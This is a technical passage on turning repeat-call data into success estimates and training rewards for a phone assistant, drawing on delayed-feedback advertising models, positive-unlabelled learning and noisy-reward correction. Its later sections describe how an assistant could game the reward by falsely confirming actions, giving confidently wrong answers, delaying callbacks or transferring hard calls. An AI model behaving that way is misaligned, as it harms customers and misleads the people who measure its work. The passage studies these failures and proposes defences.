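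Nobody asked the users, so even the lower figures depend on Google employees' judgement of Google's results. Still, the examples suggest that leaving doesn't always mean failure. The page for "1 USD in GBP" showed the exchange rate, while the page for a taxi fare from LaGuardia airport didn't show the fare. Whether leaving probably meant success or failure depends on the request and on what the page displayed.

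For the same reason, a company with a phone assistant should estimate *u* separately for each kind of request. The Google percentages don't apply to phone calls, because typing a query takes less effort than calling, and people may abandon a search because they lost interest.

Later researchers tried to detect good abandonment automatically. Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, added users' touch gestures to information about the query and session, and reached 75% accuracy. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, point out that earlier studies had made such predictions only offline. On a phone line, the nearest equivalent to a gesture might be whether the caller listened to the whole answer or interrupted it. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such signals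 separate good hang-ups from bad ones on a phone assistant.

### Why call logs and surveys disagree

According to a call-centre rule of thumb, resolution rates from call logs run 10 to 20 percent above those from surveys. No published comparison of both methods on the same calls seems to support this, and it is unclear whether the gap is in percent or percentage points.

One possible cause is silent failure. A log that counts every call without a repeat as resolved gives a resolution rate of 1 − *R*, while the true rate is 1 − *u*. The log therefore overstates resolution by:

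*u*(1 − *f*) − (1 − *u*)*s*

The log overstates the resolution rate by the share of calls that failed without a return call, minus the share that succeeded but led to one anyway. Using the return rates from Rotterdam's line A as stand-ins, the overstatement would be 10 points if 31% of calls failed and 20 points if 47% did. If fewer than about 14% failed, the log would understate the resolution rate, because callers who succeeded but returned would outnumber those who failed and did not. Silent failure can therefore explain the claimed gap, but at these return rates only on a line where many calls fail.

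Survey non-response could produce the gap even if the log were accurate. Suppose that 80% of calls succeed, and that callers with an unsolved problem are twice as likely as other callers to answer the survey. The surveyed resolution rate would then be 67%, 13 points below the log. If callers with an unsolved problem instead replied half as often as the others, because many hang up before the survey starts, the surveyed rate would be 89%, and the log would seem to undercount resolved calls.

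The log's definition of resolution can matter more than either of these. Ata and Kaşıkaralar (2026), in *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers*, say that 97.36% of agent-handled contacts in data from a US bank "are resolved with a single service". They mean that the caller needed only one agent during the contact, which suits their purpose of deciding which agent should take each call. But this definition also includes customers who got a wrong answer from one agent, or who hung up and called again the next day. A company that compared such a figure with a survey would find a large gap that had little to do with how customers behave after a call.

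### Asking a sample of silent callers

A company can survey a random sample of callers who hung up and made no repeat contact within the window, asking whether the call solved their problem. This gives an estimate of how often calls fail when the caller never returns. The company should wait until the window has closed, because the survey may remind people of an unsolved problem and prompt them to call back.

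Suppose 100 people answer and 36 say the call failed. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from using a sample, is:

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 100) = 0.048

That is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 45%. A sample of 400 would halve the error.

The company can now give each silent call a 0.36 probability of failure instead of labelling it a success. It can refine this estimate using what the log shows about the hang-up. Suppose 40 of the 100 callers had just heard an answer and 60 hung up before hearing one, and that 6 of the first group and 30 of the second report a failure. Silent callers who had heard an answer should then get a probability of 0.15, and those who hung up earlier should get 0.50. Each estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but the 35-point difference between them is large enough to be useful.

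To find *f* and *s* as well, the company also needs to ask a sample of the callers who came back. Suppose 28.5% of hang-ups lead to a return, and 86% of the returning callers say that their first call failed. The share of all hang-ups that failed is then:

*u* = 0.285 × 0.86 + 0.715 × 0.36 = 0.50

Failed callers who returned make up 0.245 of all hang-ups, so *f* is 0.245 / 0.50, or 0.49. Successful callers who returned make up 0.04, so *s* is 0.04 / 0.50, or 0.08. The two surveys therefore recover line A's rates, on which these numbers are based. Sampling error carries over to the results. If the failure rate among silent callers could be anywhere from 27% to 45%, *f* could range from 0.56 down to 0.43.

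These calculations assume that people reply equally often whether their call failed or not. If the company had to contact 250 silent callers to get its 100 answers, the true failure rate among silent callers also depends on the 150 who didn't reply.

| Assumption about who replied | Failure rate among silent callers |
|---|---|
| All 150 who didn't reply had successful calls | 14% |
| Failed callers replied twice as often as the others | 22% |
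| Both groups replied equally often | 36% |
| Failed callers replied half as often as the others | 53% |
| All 150 who didn't reply had failed calls | 74% |

Even the moderate assumptions move the estimate by 14 to 17 points, about three times the standard error. A larger survey with the same response rate would shrink the standard error but leave these differences unchanged. At the IRS survey's 1.9% response rate, 100 answers would require about 5,300 contacts, and the possible range would run from about 1% to 99%.

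The company would do better to pick a random sample of the 150 people who didn't reply, say, 50, and keep calling and texting them until they answer. If 24 of the 50 report a failure, the estimated rate among all 150 is 48%. The overall estimate is then (36 + 0.48 × 150) / 250, or 43%, with a standard error still about 5 points. Some people will never answer, but the fewer there are, the less their absence can distort the result.

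The bank should ask both whether the problem is solved and whether the call solved it, because a customer who found her answer on a forum will say yes to the first question. A customer who wrongly believes that her card is frozen will report success however the questions are worded, so the bank should also check the accounts of the 64 people who reported success. If four of them are mistaken, the number of failures rises from 36 to 40.

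### Learning from returns and silence

A survey of 100 callers gives averages, but the company has to label each call. It could train a classifier, a model that estimates the probability of an outcome from features of a call, such as the transcript and the point at which the caller hung up. The company has examples of probable failures, because some callers returned, but it has no reliable examples of success, because the calls with no repeat include both successes and failures. Training on such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. The "positive" cases are the ones the model is meant to find, in this case the failures.

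Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to do this under two assumptions. Applied to calls, their method assumes that only failed callers return, and that every failed caller has the same probability *c* of returning, whatever the features of the call. They call this condition "selected completely at random". For a call with features *x*, it follows that:

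P(return | *x*) = P(failed | *x*) × *c*

The company can train an ordinary classifier to predict returns, then divide its output by *c* to get the probability of failure. If *c* is 0.5 and the classifier gives a call a 0.2 chance of a return, the probability that the call failed is 0.4. If the caller then does not call back, the probability falls to 0.25. Elkan and Noto put each unlabelled example into the training data twice. This call would appear once as a failure with a weight of 0.25 and once as a success with a weight of 0.75.

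They tested the correction on 500 simulated positive cases and 1,000 negative ones, with 20% of the positives labelled. From 20 labelled examples, they estimated *c* at 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2. Their methods also outperformed the best earlier method at finding protein records that belonged in a specialist database.

They estimate *c* as the classifier's average output on labelled examples held out of training. For calls, this works only if the features of every returned call make it certain that the call failed. A transcript with three errors makes failure likely but not certain, so the average would be lower than *c*. Dividing by that smaller number would make the company overestimate how many calls failed. A calibration sample avoids this problem because it measures how often callers return after a failed call.

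The assumption that only failed callers return is also wrong for a phone line. If satisfied customers return with probability *s* whatever the features of their call, the corrected formula is:

P(failed | *x*) = (P(return | *x*) − *s*) / (*f* − *s*)

With line A's rates, a call with a 0.20 probability of a return has a 0.29 probability of failure. Dividing by *f* alone would give 0.41.

Correcting for callers who never return is harder when groups give up at different rates. Suppose half of a company's callers have phone contracts and half pay by the minute, as Holmes did. The assistant fails 30% of each group. Of the failed callers, 60% of those with contracts return, but only 20% of those who pay by the minute do. Assume for simplicity that no successful callers return. Repeat calls then follow 18% of the calls from contract customers and 6% of the others. If the classifier can tell the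 groups apart, and the company divides each group's repeat-call rate by the overall average return rate of 0.40, it will estimate failure rates of 45% and 15%. It will wrongly conclude that the assistant serves the people who pay by the minute much better, when they are only less likely to call back after a failure.

Elkan and Noto point out that a classifier trained on labels can rank cases correctly even when *c* is unknown. That no longer holds when *c* differs between groups, because a failed call from someone who gives up easily can rank below a successful call from someone persistent.

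*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* proposes a weaker condition, under which the chance of a label may depend on a case's features. On the phone line, the company could use a separate *c* for each group. Dividing 18% by 0.60 and 6% by 0.20 gives the correct 30% for both. But the company has to measure those return rates, and a random sample may include too few people from a small group. If 10% of silent callers pay by the minute, a sample of 100 will include about ten of them, and the standard error of their failure rate would be around 15 points. The company should survey extra people from such groups, then weight the answers to match each group's share of the calls.

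Return rates also vary with the kind of failure. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) warns that labelled examples may be those that are "more obviously positive". A customer who gets three error messages knows that her call failed, so she may well ring again, unlike the customer who wrongly believes that her card is frozen. A classifier trained on returns would learn to recognise the error messages but would classify the false confirmation as a success. For false confirmations, *c* is close to zero, so there are almost no labelled examples to reweight, and the bank has to find these calls in its account records.

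## Estimating the outcome before the waiting period ends

Suppose a bank updates its reward model every night with that day's hang-ups, and labels each one by whether the caller has contacted the bank again yet. Eventually, 30% of hang-ups lead to a repeat contact, after exponentially distributed delays with a mean of 1.5 days. If 1,000 hang-ups are spread evenly over the day, they are half a day old on average when training starts, and about 219 of the 300 callers who will contact the bank again haven't done so yet. The model would learn a return rate of 8% instead of 30%.

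Those 219 calls are fake negatives because the callers will contact the bank again but haven't done so yet. Online advertisers have the same problem when a purchase follows a click by days or weeks. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) points out that the error runs in one direction, because a missing purchase may still arrive but a recorded one stays recorded. The bank could avoid fake negatives by waiting for every call's attribution window to close. It could also use the time since each caller hung up to estimate how likely she is to return.

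### A model with two parts

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) proposed a way to estimate early whether an ad will lead to a purchase, which may come up to a month later. Its delayed-feedback model has two parts that are trained together. For phone calls, one part would estimate the probability *p* that a repeat contact will ever come, and the other would estimate the rate λ at which it arrives if it is coming. Both can depend on features of the call, such as its topic and the point at which the caller hung up.

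The model assumes exponential delays, so a caller who is going to return has a probability of exp(−λ*e*) of still being silent after time *e*. If she returns after a delay *d*, she was one of the callers who return, and her return came at that moment. Her call contributes the product of the two to the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data:

*p* · λ · exp(−λ*d*)

If she has been silent for time *e*, either she will never return or she will return later. Her call then contributes the sum of those two probabilities:

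1 − *p* + *p* · exp(−λ*e*)

Training adjusts *p* and λ to maximize the product of these terms over all calls. For a call that ended a minute ago, the second expression is almost exactly 1 whatever *p* is, so the call hardly affects the estimate. As time passes without a repeat call, the expression approaches 1 − *p*, and the call comes to count as an ordinary negative.

The share of the second expression that comes from later returns is the chance that a silent caller will still come back:

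P(return later | silent for *e*) = *p* exp(−λ*e*) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(−λ*e*))

With *p* = 0.3 and a mean delay of 1.5 days, λ is 0.67 per day. The table follows 1,000 calls of the same age.

| Time since the call | Callers who have returned | Silent callers | Silent callers who will return | Chance that a silent caller will return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 146 | 854 | 154 | 0.18 |
| 3 days | 259 | 741 | 41 | 0.05 |
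| 7 days | 297 | 703 | 3 | 0.004 |

*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) trains its own version of the model by alternating between two steps. The first uses the current estimates to compute the chance that each silent case will still turn positive. The second retrains both parts of the model, counting each silent case partly as a positive and partly as a negative. A day-old silent call would count as 0.18 of a return and 0.82 of a non-return. Elkan and Noto split unlabelled examples in a similar way, but here the split also depends on the age of the call.

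With exponential delays, the second step estimates λ by dividing the number of returns so far by the total time that returning callers have waited, including those who haven't called back yet. Among the 1,000 day-old calls, the 146 early returns took 11 hours on average, for a total of 65 days. This average is low because the slower callers haven't returned yet. The 154 callers who will return later have already waited one day each. The estimate is therefore 146 / (65 + 154), or 0.67 per day, which is correct. A company that averaged only the delays it had seen would conclude that callers return more than three times as fast as they do.

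### The same model in medicine

Medical statisticians use the same structure when some patients will never relapse. If π is the share who eventually will, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of those who haven't relapsed by time *t*, then the share of all patients without a relapse is:

*S*(*t*) = 1 − π + π*S*ᵤ(*t*)

With exponential delays, this is the term for a silent call. Boag introduced this mixture cure model and Berkson and Gage studied it further, according to *A support vector machine-based cure rate model for interval censored data*. The model also suits outcomes unrelated to a cure. *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* applies it to autism diagnoses, which many children will never receive no matter how long researchers follow them.

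For phone calls, the name is misleading. A "cured" caller is one who will never call again, and that includes people who gave up.

Cure models need enough follow-up to distinguish patients who will never relapse from those who haven't relapsed yet. *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* recommends checking whether the curve of patients without a relapse is flat by the end of the study. A company could make the same check by plotting the share of callers who have not contacted it again. That share will keep falling if unrelated contacts count, so the model works better if the company counts only contacts about the same problem.

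Medical researchers also have an alternative to exponential delays. *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* describes a common version that uses a Cox model for the timing. In a Cox model, each patient's features raise or lower a baseline rate by a constant factor, and the baseline can change over time in any way.

### Tests on advertising data

Chapelle used data from the advertising company Criteo and reported that the model was effective on real traffic logs. Criteo released the data in August 2014 (Tien, 2014, *Criteo releases its first public dataset*), and many later methods use it as a benchmark. *Criteo Conversion Logs* (Yang and Zhan, 2024) describes the dataset as about 16 million records from 60 days. Advertisers counted purchases for 30 days after a click.

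Yoshikawa and Imai got mixed results with Chapelle's model on these data. For each of six periods, they trained on 50,000 clicks from three days, hid every purchase made after the third day, and tested on 10,000 later clicks. The table gives the average log loss, which penalizes inaccurate probabilities, so lower is better.

| Campaigns | No correction | Chapelle's model | Yoshikawa and Imai's model |
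|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.357 | 0.345 | 0.344 |
| Recent only | 0.282 | 0.369 | 0.258 |

On all campaigns, both corrections reduced the loss by 3% to 4%. On recent campaigns, Chapelle's model did worse than no correction, though its scores there varied widely. The test labels also contained fake negatives, because Yoshikawa and Imai counted a click as a negative if the purchase came after the test period ended. The test is therefore somewhat unfair to any model that predicts late purchases correctly.

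*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) used the final outcomes instead. They trained on a random tenth of the Criteo data, tested on the rest, and repeated this 40 times. Chapelle's model often failed to converge, especially in the first two weeks, when few purchases had arrived. It still predicted poorly after they excluded those failures. It took 42 minutes to fit on average, compared with 5 seconds for the uncorrected model. Their method fits the uncorrected model first, then adjusts it for the purchases still expected to arrive. This took 2 minutes and gave better predictions.

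In a simulation with exponential delays, Chapelle's model came closer to the truth than any other method without access to the final outcomes. With an average purchase probability of about 30% and a mean delay of four days, the uncorrected estimate was still about 5 percentage points too low after two months. When Safari and colleagues generated delays from a Weibull distribution, in which the rate of purchases can change over time, Chapelle's model remained biased. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) also found the model "a bit unstable" on public data and suggested the exponential assumption as the reason. The model still predicted delayed purchases better than methods that ignored the delay.

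When the simulated delay averaged two days, the uncorrected model was almost as accurate as the others, presumably because most clicks in a two-month dataset were old enough for their outcomes to be known. Phone callers may return that quickly, so a company that trains on several months of old calls may not need a correction. It would still need one if it trained on yesterday's calls.

### Four ways to handle fresh calls

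The simplest alternative to modelling the delay is to wait for the full window. The labels are then complete, apart from returns after the window, but the model can't train on recent calls. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that 58.7% of purchases in a newer Criteo dataset, from 2020, came on the first day, so waiting 30 days holds back many labels that were already correct. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a five-minute delay in updating Twitter's ad models could be very damaging. New ad campaigns appear by the hour, whereas the reasons people phone a bank probably change more slowly, so a longer wait is acceptable for a phone line.

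Ktena and colleagues chose to label at once and correct later. Every ad view enters the training data immediately as a negative. If the user clicks on the ad, the same view enters again as a positive, and the earlier negative stays. For the bank, 1,000 calls would produce 1,000 negatives and eventually 300 positives. An uncorrected model would learn a return rate of 300 / 1,300, or 23%. If *b* is this distorted rate, the true rate is:

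*p* = *b* / (1 − *b*) = 0.23 / 0.77 = 0.30

The company can apply this formula to the model's output or weight the examples during training. Each positive gets a weight of 1 + *p*, here 1.3, and each negative gets (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*), here 0.91. The positives then make up 390 of a total weight of 1,300, the correct 30%. Because the model is still learning *p*, the company has to calculate the weights from the model's current estimate.

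In a live test at Twitter, revenue per thousand ad requests was 55% higher when training corrected for delayed clicks. This large gain was measured only against uncorrected training, and the outcome was a click on a video ad, which comes within minutes or a day. Which correction worked best also depended on the model. Chapelle's method scored best with a simple linear model on public data, but with a neural network on Twitter's data, all three corrections that were new to this problem beat it.

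Reweighting leaves each call in the data once, with the label it has so far. Yasui and colleagues, in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020), learn the weights by pretending that old data are new. Applied to calls, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Take calls old enough for the outcome to be known, and choose an earlier date as an artificial deadline.
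2. Discard calls made after that date, and hide all returns that came after it.
3. Train one model to predict which of the eventual returns had arrived by the deadline, and another to predict which silent calls would stay silent, using the age and features of each call.
4. Use the predictions to weight fresh calls.

For the day-old calls in the example, 49% of the eventual returns have arrived, so each observed return gets a weight of 1 / 0.49, or about 2.05. Each call with no return yet gets a weight of 0.82, the chance that the caller will never return. The 146 returns then count as 300 and the 854 silent calls as 700. This method doesn't assume any particular shape for the delay, but it assumes that callers return as quickly now as they did in the old data.

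*Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) also trains a second model on artificially shortened data to tell fake negatives from true ones. This model did worse on purchases with long delays because some of them hadn't happened even by the real end of the data, so it learned to treat them as true negatives. A phone company would have the same problem with repeat calls about insurance claims if its old data covered only two weeks. Even a model given every final label was less accurate on cases with long delays, which suggests that late buyers are inherently harder to recognise.

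A fourth approach is to wait briefly and then correct. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) first labels each case after a short wait, which catches quick purchases, and adds a positive copy if a purchase comes later. Once the full window has passed, it also adds a copy of each confirmed negative. Without those copies, cases that turn positive late would appear twice and true negatives once, so the training data would contain too many of the kinds of case that tend to turn positive. The method went into use in Alibaba's display advertising, with reported conversion-rate improvements of over 6% in several settings.

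### Learning the delay from today's returns

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, also wait briefly, but they keep the late purchases out of the main model altogether. Each click enters training once, after a short wait *o*, with a label for whether a purchase has come by then. If *F*(*o*) is the share of eventual purchases that arrive within that time, then:

P(purchase by *o*) = P(purchase within the full window) × *F*(*o*)

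At the bank, 14.6% of calls lead to a return within a day, and *F* for one day is 0.487, so the eventual return rate is 0.146 / 0.487, or 0.30. The early labels alone aren't enough to estimate *F*, because a one-day return rate of 14.6% would also fit a line where only 15% of callers ever return but nearly all of them do so within a day.

Li and colleagues therefore use a separate model to learn *F* from the purchases arriving now, including those from clicks made days or weeks ago. This keeps the delay curve current, but changes in traffic can distort it. With steady traffic, 13% of the repeat contacts reaching the bank at any moment would come from calls made two to three days earlier. If a failed app update had caused five times as many calls in that period, and those callers returned as often as others, the share would be 42%, and callers would seem to be returning much more slowly than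 before. To correct for this, Li and colleagues compare each arriving purchase with the number expected from the clicks made at each earlier time.

In a live test in the advertising system of the video app Kwai, the method raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%, and Kwai then adopted it for all its traffic. Comparing these gains with Twitter's 55% doesn't show which method is better, because the tests measured different outcomes and the companies started from different systems.

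Kwai's system serves billions of requests a day, whereas a phone line may get a few thousand calls, so chance variation matters more for the phone line. Dividing by *F* magnifies that variation along with the return rate. With 1,000 day-old calls, the estimated return rate would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points even if *F* were known exactly, compared with 1.4 points after the full wait. The bank would need about 2.5 times as many calls to get the full-wait precision on day one.

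Other recent work could help with particular features of phone data:

- Later behaviour can improve the forecast before the outcome arrives, as *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model with Post-Click Information in Recommender Systems* (2022) found for online shopping. A bank could use the fact that a caller opened its app an hour after hanging up.
- A positive label can also be reversed. Chapelle's model assumes that a purchase stays a purchase, but customers return goods. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) provides a public dataset from the shopping site Taobao and a method that predicts the purchase and the refund in turn. On a phone line, an apparent repeat contact may turn out to concern something else once an agent has dealt with it.
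- *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) extends the approach from whether a customer buys to how much she spends. The equivalent for a call centre might be the total cost of the contacts that follow a call.

### Closing hours, outages and new versions

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these methods on repeat calls to a phone assistant. The exponential delay is likely to fit badly. Yoshikawa and Imai note that even in Chapelle's data the delays were often periodic, and on a phone line they also depend on opening hours. If a customer hangs up just as the line closes for the weekend, the formula lowers the chance of a return from 0.30 to 0.18 after a day. It should still be 0.30, because the customer has not yet been able to call back.

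A company can handle this by replacing λ*e* in the formulas with the sum of the hourly rates since the call, and setting the rate to zero while the line is closed. *RehearsalBench* estimates how many calls of each type arrive in each hour on different days of the week, and a similar profile could serve as a first guess for these rates. Yoshikawa and Imai's method instead spaces points evenly along the time since the click and fits a separate rate around each one. For phone calls, the model would also need the time of the first call, because Monday morning is 16 hours after a Sunday afternoon hang-up but almost three days after a Friday morning one.

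The delay curve may also differ between kinds of call and change suddenly. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays in advertising differ between advertisers, often fit no standard curve and can change over time. An outage on the phone line can change callers' delays overnight. If the line is down for the first day after a call, a caller who is still silent on day 2 has had only one day to return. The formula would put her chance of returning later at 0.10 when it should be 0.18. An outage in the bank's app changes *p* as well, because many callers will keep ringing until the app works again.

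A new version of the assistant can cause a less visible error by changing how soon callers return. Suppose 30% of callers still return eventually, but the new version irritates them and 75% of those returns come on the first day instead of 48.7%. The first-day return rate is then 22.5%. If the bank divides that by the old 0.487, it will estimate that 46% of callers will return and may reject a version that leads to no more repeat contacts than the old one. Comparing versions by early estimates is therefore risky until the bank has measured the delay for each version.

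### From a predicted return to a probability of failure

Advertisers care about purchases themselves, so a better forecast of purchases is valuable in itself. On a phone line, the model forecasts only a repeat contact, and the company still has to convert that forecast into a probability that the call failed.

Suppose a call has a 0.86 probability of failure if the caller eventually returns and 0.36 if she never does, as in the earlier example based on Rotterdam's line A. If early and late returns are equally strong evidence, the probability of failure for a caller who has been silent for a day is:

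0.18 × 0.86 + 0.82 × 0.36 = 0.45

If the caller hasn't called back after three days, the probability that the call failed is 0.39. After seven days it is 0.36, and it can't fall any further because 36% of the calls that never lead to a return are silent failures.

A more accurate forecast of returns can make a bad call look better. If the assistant falsely confirmed that it had frozen a card, a good model will give the call a low *p*, as the classifier trained on returns does. A bank that treated a low *p* as a forecast of success would reward the false confirmation without waiting to see whether the customer called back.

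## Turning repeat contacts into a training reward

Once the bank has estimated the chance that a call failed, it has to turn that estimate into a reward for the assistant.

### Hard and graded rewards

The simplest reward for a call is 0 if the caller returns and 1 if she doesn't. A graded reward instead equals the estimated probability that the call solved the problem. With line A's return rates and even starting odds, that probability is 0.14 if she returns and 0.64 if she doesn't.

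If every call starts from the same odds, grading changes very little. The graded reward is then 0.14 plus half the hard reward, so it ranks the calls in the same order. In one common training method, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's spread. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, point out that this step cancels any such rescaling, so rewards of 0.14 and 0.64 would produce the same updates as 0 and 1.

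A graded reward matters when calls start with different probabilities of failure. The woman who hung up after hearing her balance started at 0.20, so the assistant gets a reward of 0.88 when she doesn't call back. The man who hung up after three errors started at 0.80, so the assistant gets only 0.31 when he doesn't call back. The hard rule would give 1 to both calls. But if calls that end after an answer start with a lower probability of failure, the assistant can raise its reward by answering sooner, even wrongly. The bank therefore needs to check the answers before it assigns those calls a lower probability.

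Graded rewards also go out of date. Suppose the share of calls the assistant solves rises from 50% to 70%. If the bank still uses 0.14 and 0.64, the average reward rises only from 0.50 to 0.54, because those values assume that half of all calls fail.

### Correcting for known error rates

Loss correction avoids this problem. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies how to train a classifier when some labels are randomly flipped, at a different rate for each class. If the bank labels a call "failed" when the customer contacts it again and "solved" otherwise, a solved call gets the wrong label with probability *s* and a failed call with probability 1 − *f*.

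A classifier learns by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for poor predictions. Let *L*(solved) be the loss on a call if its true outcome was success, and *L*(failed) the loss if it was failure. The corrected losses are:

After silence: [*f* × *L*(solved) − *s* × *L*(failed)] / (*f* − *s*)

After a return: [(1 − *s*) × *L*(failed) − (1 − *f*) × *L*(solved)] / (*f* − *s*)

With line A's rates, the loss after silence is 1.20 *L*(solved) − 0.20 *L*(failed), and the loss after a return is 2.24 *L*(failed) − 1.24 *L*(solved). Of the calls that were truly solved, 92% get the first loss and 8% get the second, so their average loss is exactly *L*(solved). The errors cancel in the same way for failed calls. The method requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1, which here means *f* must be larger than *s*.

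Cai and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. For calls, the corrected reward is (hard reward − 1 + *f*) / (*f* − *s*), which is 1.20 after silence and −1.24 after a return. Solved calls then earn 1 on average and failed calls 0, so an assistant that solves 70% of its calls earns an average reward of 0.70, with no need to update the starting odds. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar correction for agents that operate a computer, where an imperfect vision model judges whether the agent finished its task.

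The correction adds noise, so when half of calls fail, the bank needs nearly five times as many corrected rewards as true outcomes to measure the share of solved calls with the same precision.

### When the error rates are wrong

Natarajan and colleagues tested how much the exact rates matter by giving their method rates that were off by up to 0.4. Accuracy on six benchmark datasets mostly stayed close to what it was with the true rates. Cai and colleagues ran a similar test on maths problems, using a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. Underestimating the error rates did little harm, but overestimating them lowered performance, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies the noise. If the bank assumed an *f* of 0.30 and an *s* of 0.14, a single return would carry a reward of −4.4.

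If the true rates are the same for every call, errors in the estimated rates only rescale or shift the reward. Solved calls still earn more on average than failed ones, as they do under the hard rule (0.92 versus 0.51), so training favors solving calls even without correction.

This also applies to the method that worked best for Cai and colleagues, which needs only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers. On line A, it would give silence a reward of 0.08 and a return −0.92, in both cases the hard reward minus 0.92. In tests on four models with real checkers, it still raised average maths scores by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over uncorrected training, possibly because they used the corrected rewards without the usual group normalisation. To estimate the error rate, they sent a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker, much as a bank might re-examine a sample of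 silent calls.

Error rates that vary from call to call are more dangerous. In another test, the checker rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while both corrections raised it to more than 31%, even though they assume constant error rates. The problem could still be harder on a phone line. Training with a single correction for all calls would favour whatever the assistant says to customers who rarely call back, such as those who pay by the minute.

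### Hard problems, outages and persistent callers

Some calls lead to returns whatever the assistant does. A disputed payment may need three calls even with perfect service, an outage makes everyone ring again, and some customers simply phone often. These influences are called confounders when they also differ between the calls being compared. Suppose the new version of an assistant happens to receive more disputes than the old one did:

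| | Balance calls | Disputed payments | Return rate, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% of 800 return | 40% of 200 return | 16.0% |
| New version | 8% of 500 return | 35% of 500 return | 21.5% |

The new version does better on both kinds of call and worse overall. Comparing calls within each problem type removes the error.

The bank can build the same comparison into the reward by subtracting the average for the problem type. If 10% of balance callers and 40% of dispute callers normally call back, a balance call scores 0.10 when the customer doesn't call back and -0.90 when they do, while a dispute call scores 0.40 or -0.60. Without this step, a reward model may learn to give every dispute a low score, and an assistant that can transfer callers may learn to transfer disputes to avoid those scores. The bank could also compare calls from the same hour to account for outages,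 and use each customer's own history to account for frequent callers.

The bank has to group calls by what it knew before the assistant acted, such as the caller's opening request. If it instead groups all calls with three error messages, it compares the man's call only with others that went equally badly, so the comparison can't show the harm the errors did.

Unlike grouping, random assignment can remove differences that the bank hasn't recorded. If chance decides which version answers, both versions should get about the same mix of problems, outages and callers. Assigning customers is better than assigning single calls, because someone who rings back then reaches the same version. Stoianov and colleagues compared their chat agents this way. In the main test, with about 17,500 conversations for each system, repeat contacts fell by 15% relative to the old bot, while the share of reviewed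 conversations with a consultation error fell by 64%, from 25.9% to 9.3%. The repeat rate improved along with the advice, but the size of its fall gave little idea of how much the advice had improved.

A bank running such a trial would need about 25,000 calls for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the return rate from 20% to 19%.

### Fewer returns without more solutions

Suppose an assistant fails 30% of its callers, and 49% of those callers return, along with 8% of the others. The overall return rate is 20.3%. A new version also fails 30%, but only 30% of the failed callers now return, so the overall rate drops to 14.6%. A randomised trial would confirm the drop, because callers do return less often. The new version solves no more problems than the old one, but if the corrected reward still used the old return rates, the estimated share of solved calls would be 84%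 instead of 70%.

An assistant could reduce repeat calls without solving callers' problems by stating wrong answers more confidently, by telling callers to allow ten working days, which pushes their next call past the end of the window, or by being so tiresome that people give up. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces responses after which callers tend not to call back, and callers very rarely call back after being falsely told that their card is frozen.

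The reward can also penalize good practice. Suppose the assistant starts ending its calls by asking customers to ring back if the problem persists. If 70% of callers with unsolved problems and 12% of those with solved problems now return, the overall return rate rises to 29.4%. A corrected reward that still uses the old return rates would put the share of solved calls at 48%, although the true share is still 70%.

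Checking a sample of silent calls, as in the calibration surveys described earlier, can expose both errors. In the first example, failures make up 19% of the silent calls under the old version and 25% under the new one. Reliably detecting a difference this small takes about 900 checked calls per version. That is a lot of surveys, but software can do the checking for requests that leave a trace in the customer's account, such as freezing a card. The bank should remeasure *f* and *s* for each new version before training on its calls.

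Another defence is to base part of the reward on something the caller's behaviour can't affect. If the assistant announces an action that the account records don't show, the bank can set the reward to zero whether or not the customer returns. Stoianov and colleagues apply a similar principle, with a reward that depends largely on how many of the agent's factual claims are supported by the documents and customer records it looked up. Reviewers found unsupported claims in 0.6% of this agent's answers, compared with 5.0% for a version that learned by imitating a stronger model.

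### Customers who thanked the agent for failing

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulates an agent learning from customers who can't tell whether it succeeded. The agents were small language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that handled airline and retail requests in a customer-service benchmark. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customers. The benchmark checked the final state of a database that the customers could not see.

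Each agent served 30 customers a day for 30 days, and every night it trained on the conversations that a judge had accepted. In one condition the judge was the database check, and in the other it was a separate model that read the customer's closing reaction and accepted the conversation only if it clearly favoured the agent. Each condition had three runs per model size. Every third day the agents were tested on new airline and retail tasks, plus telecoms tasks, which they had never practised.

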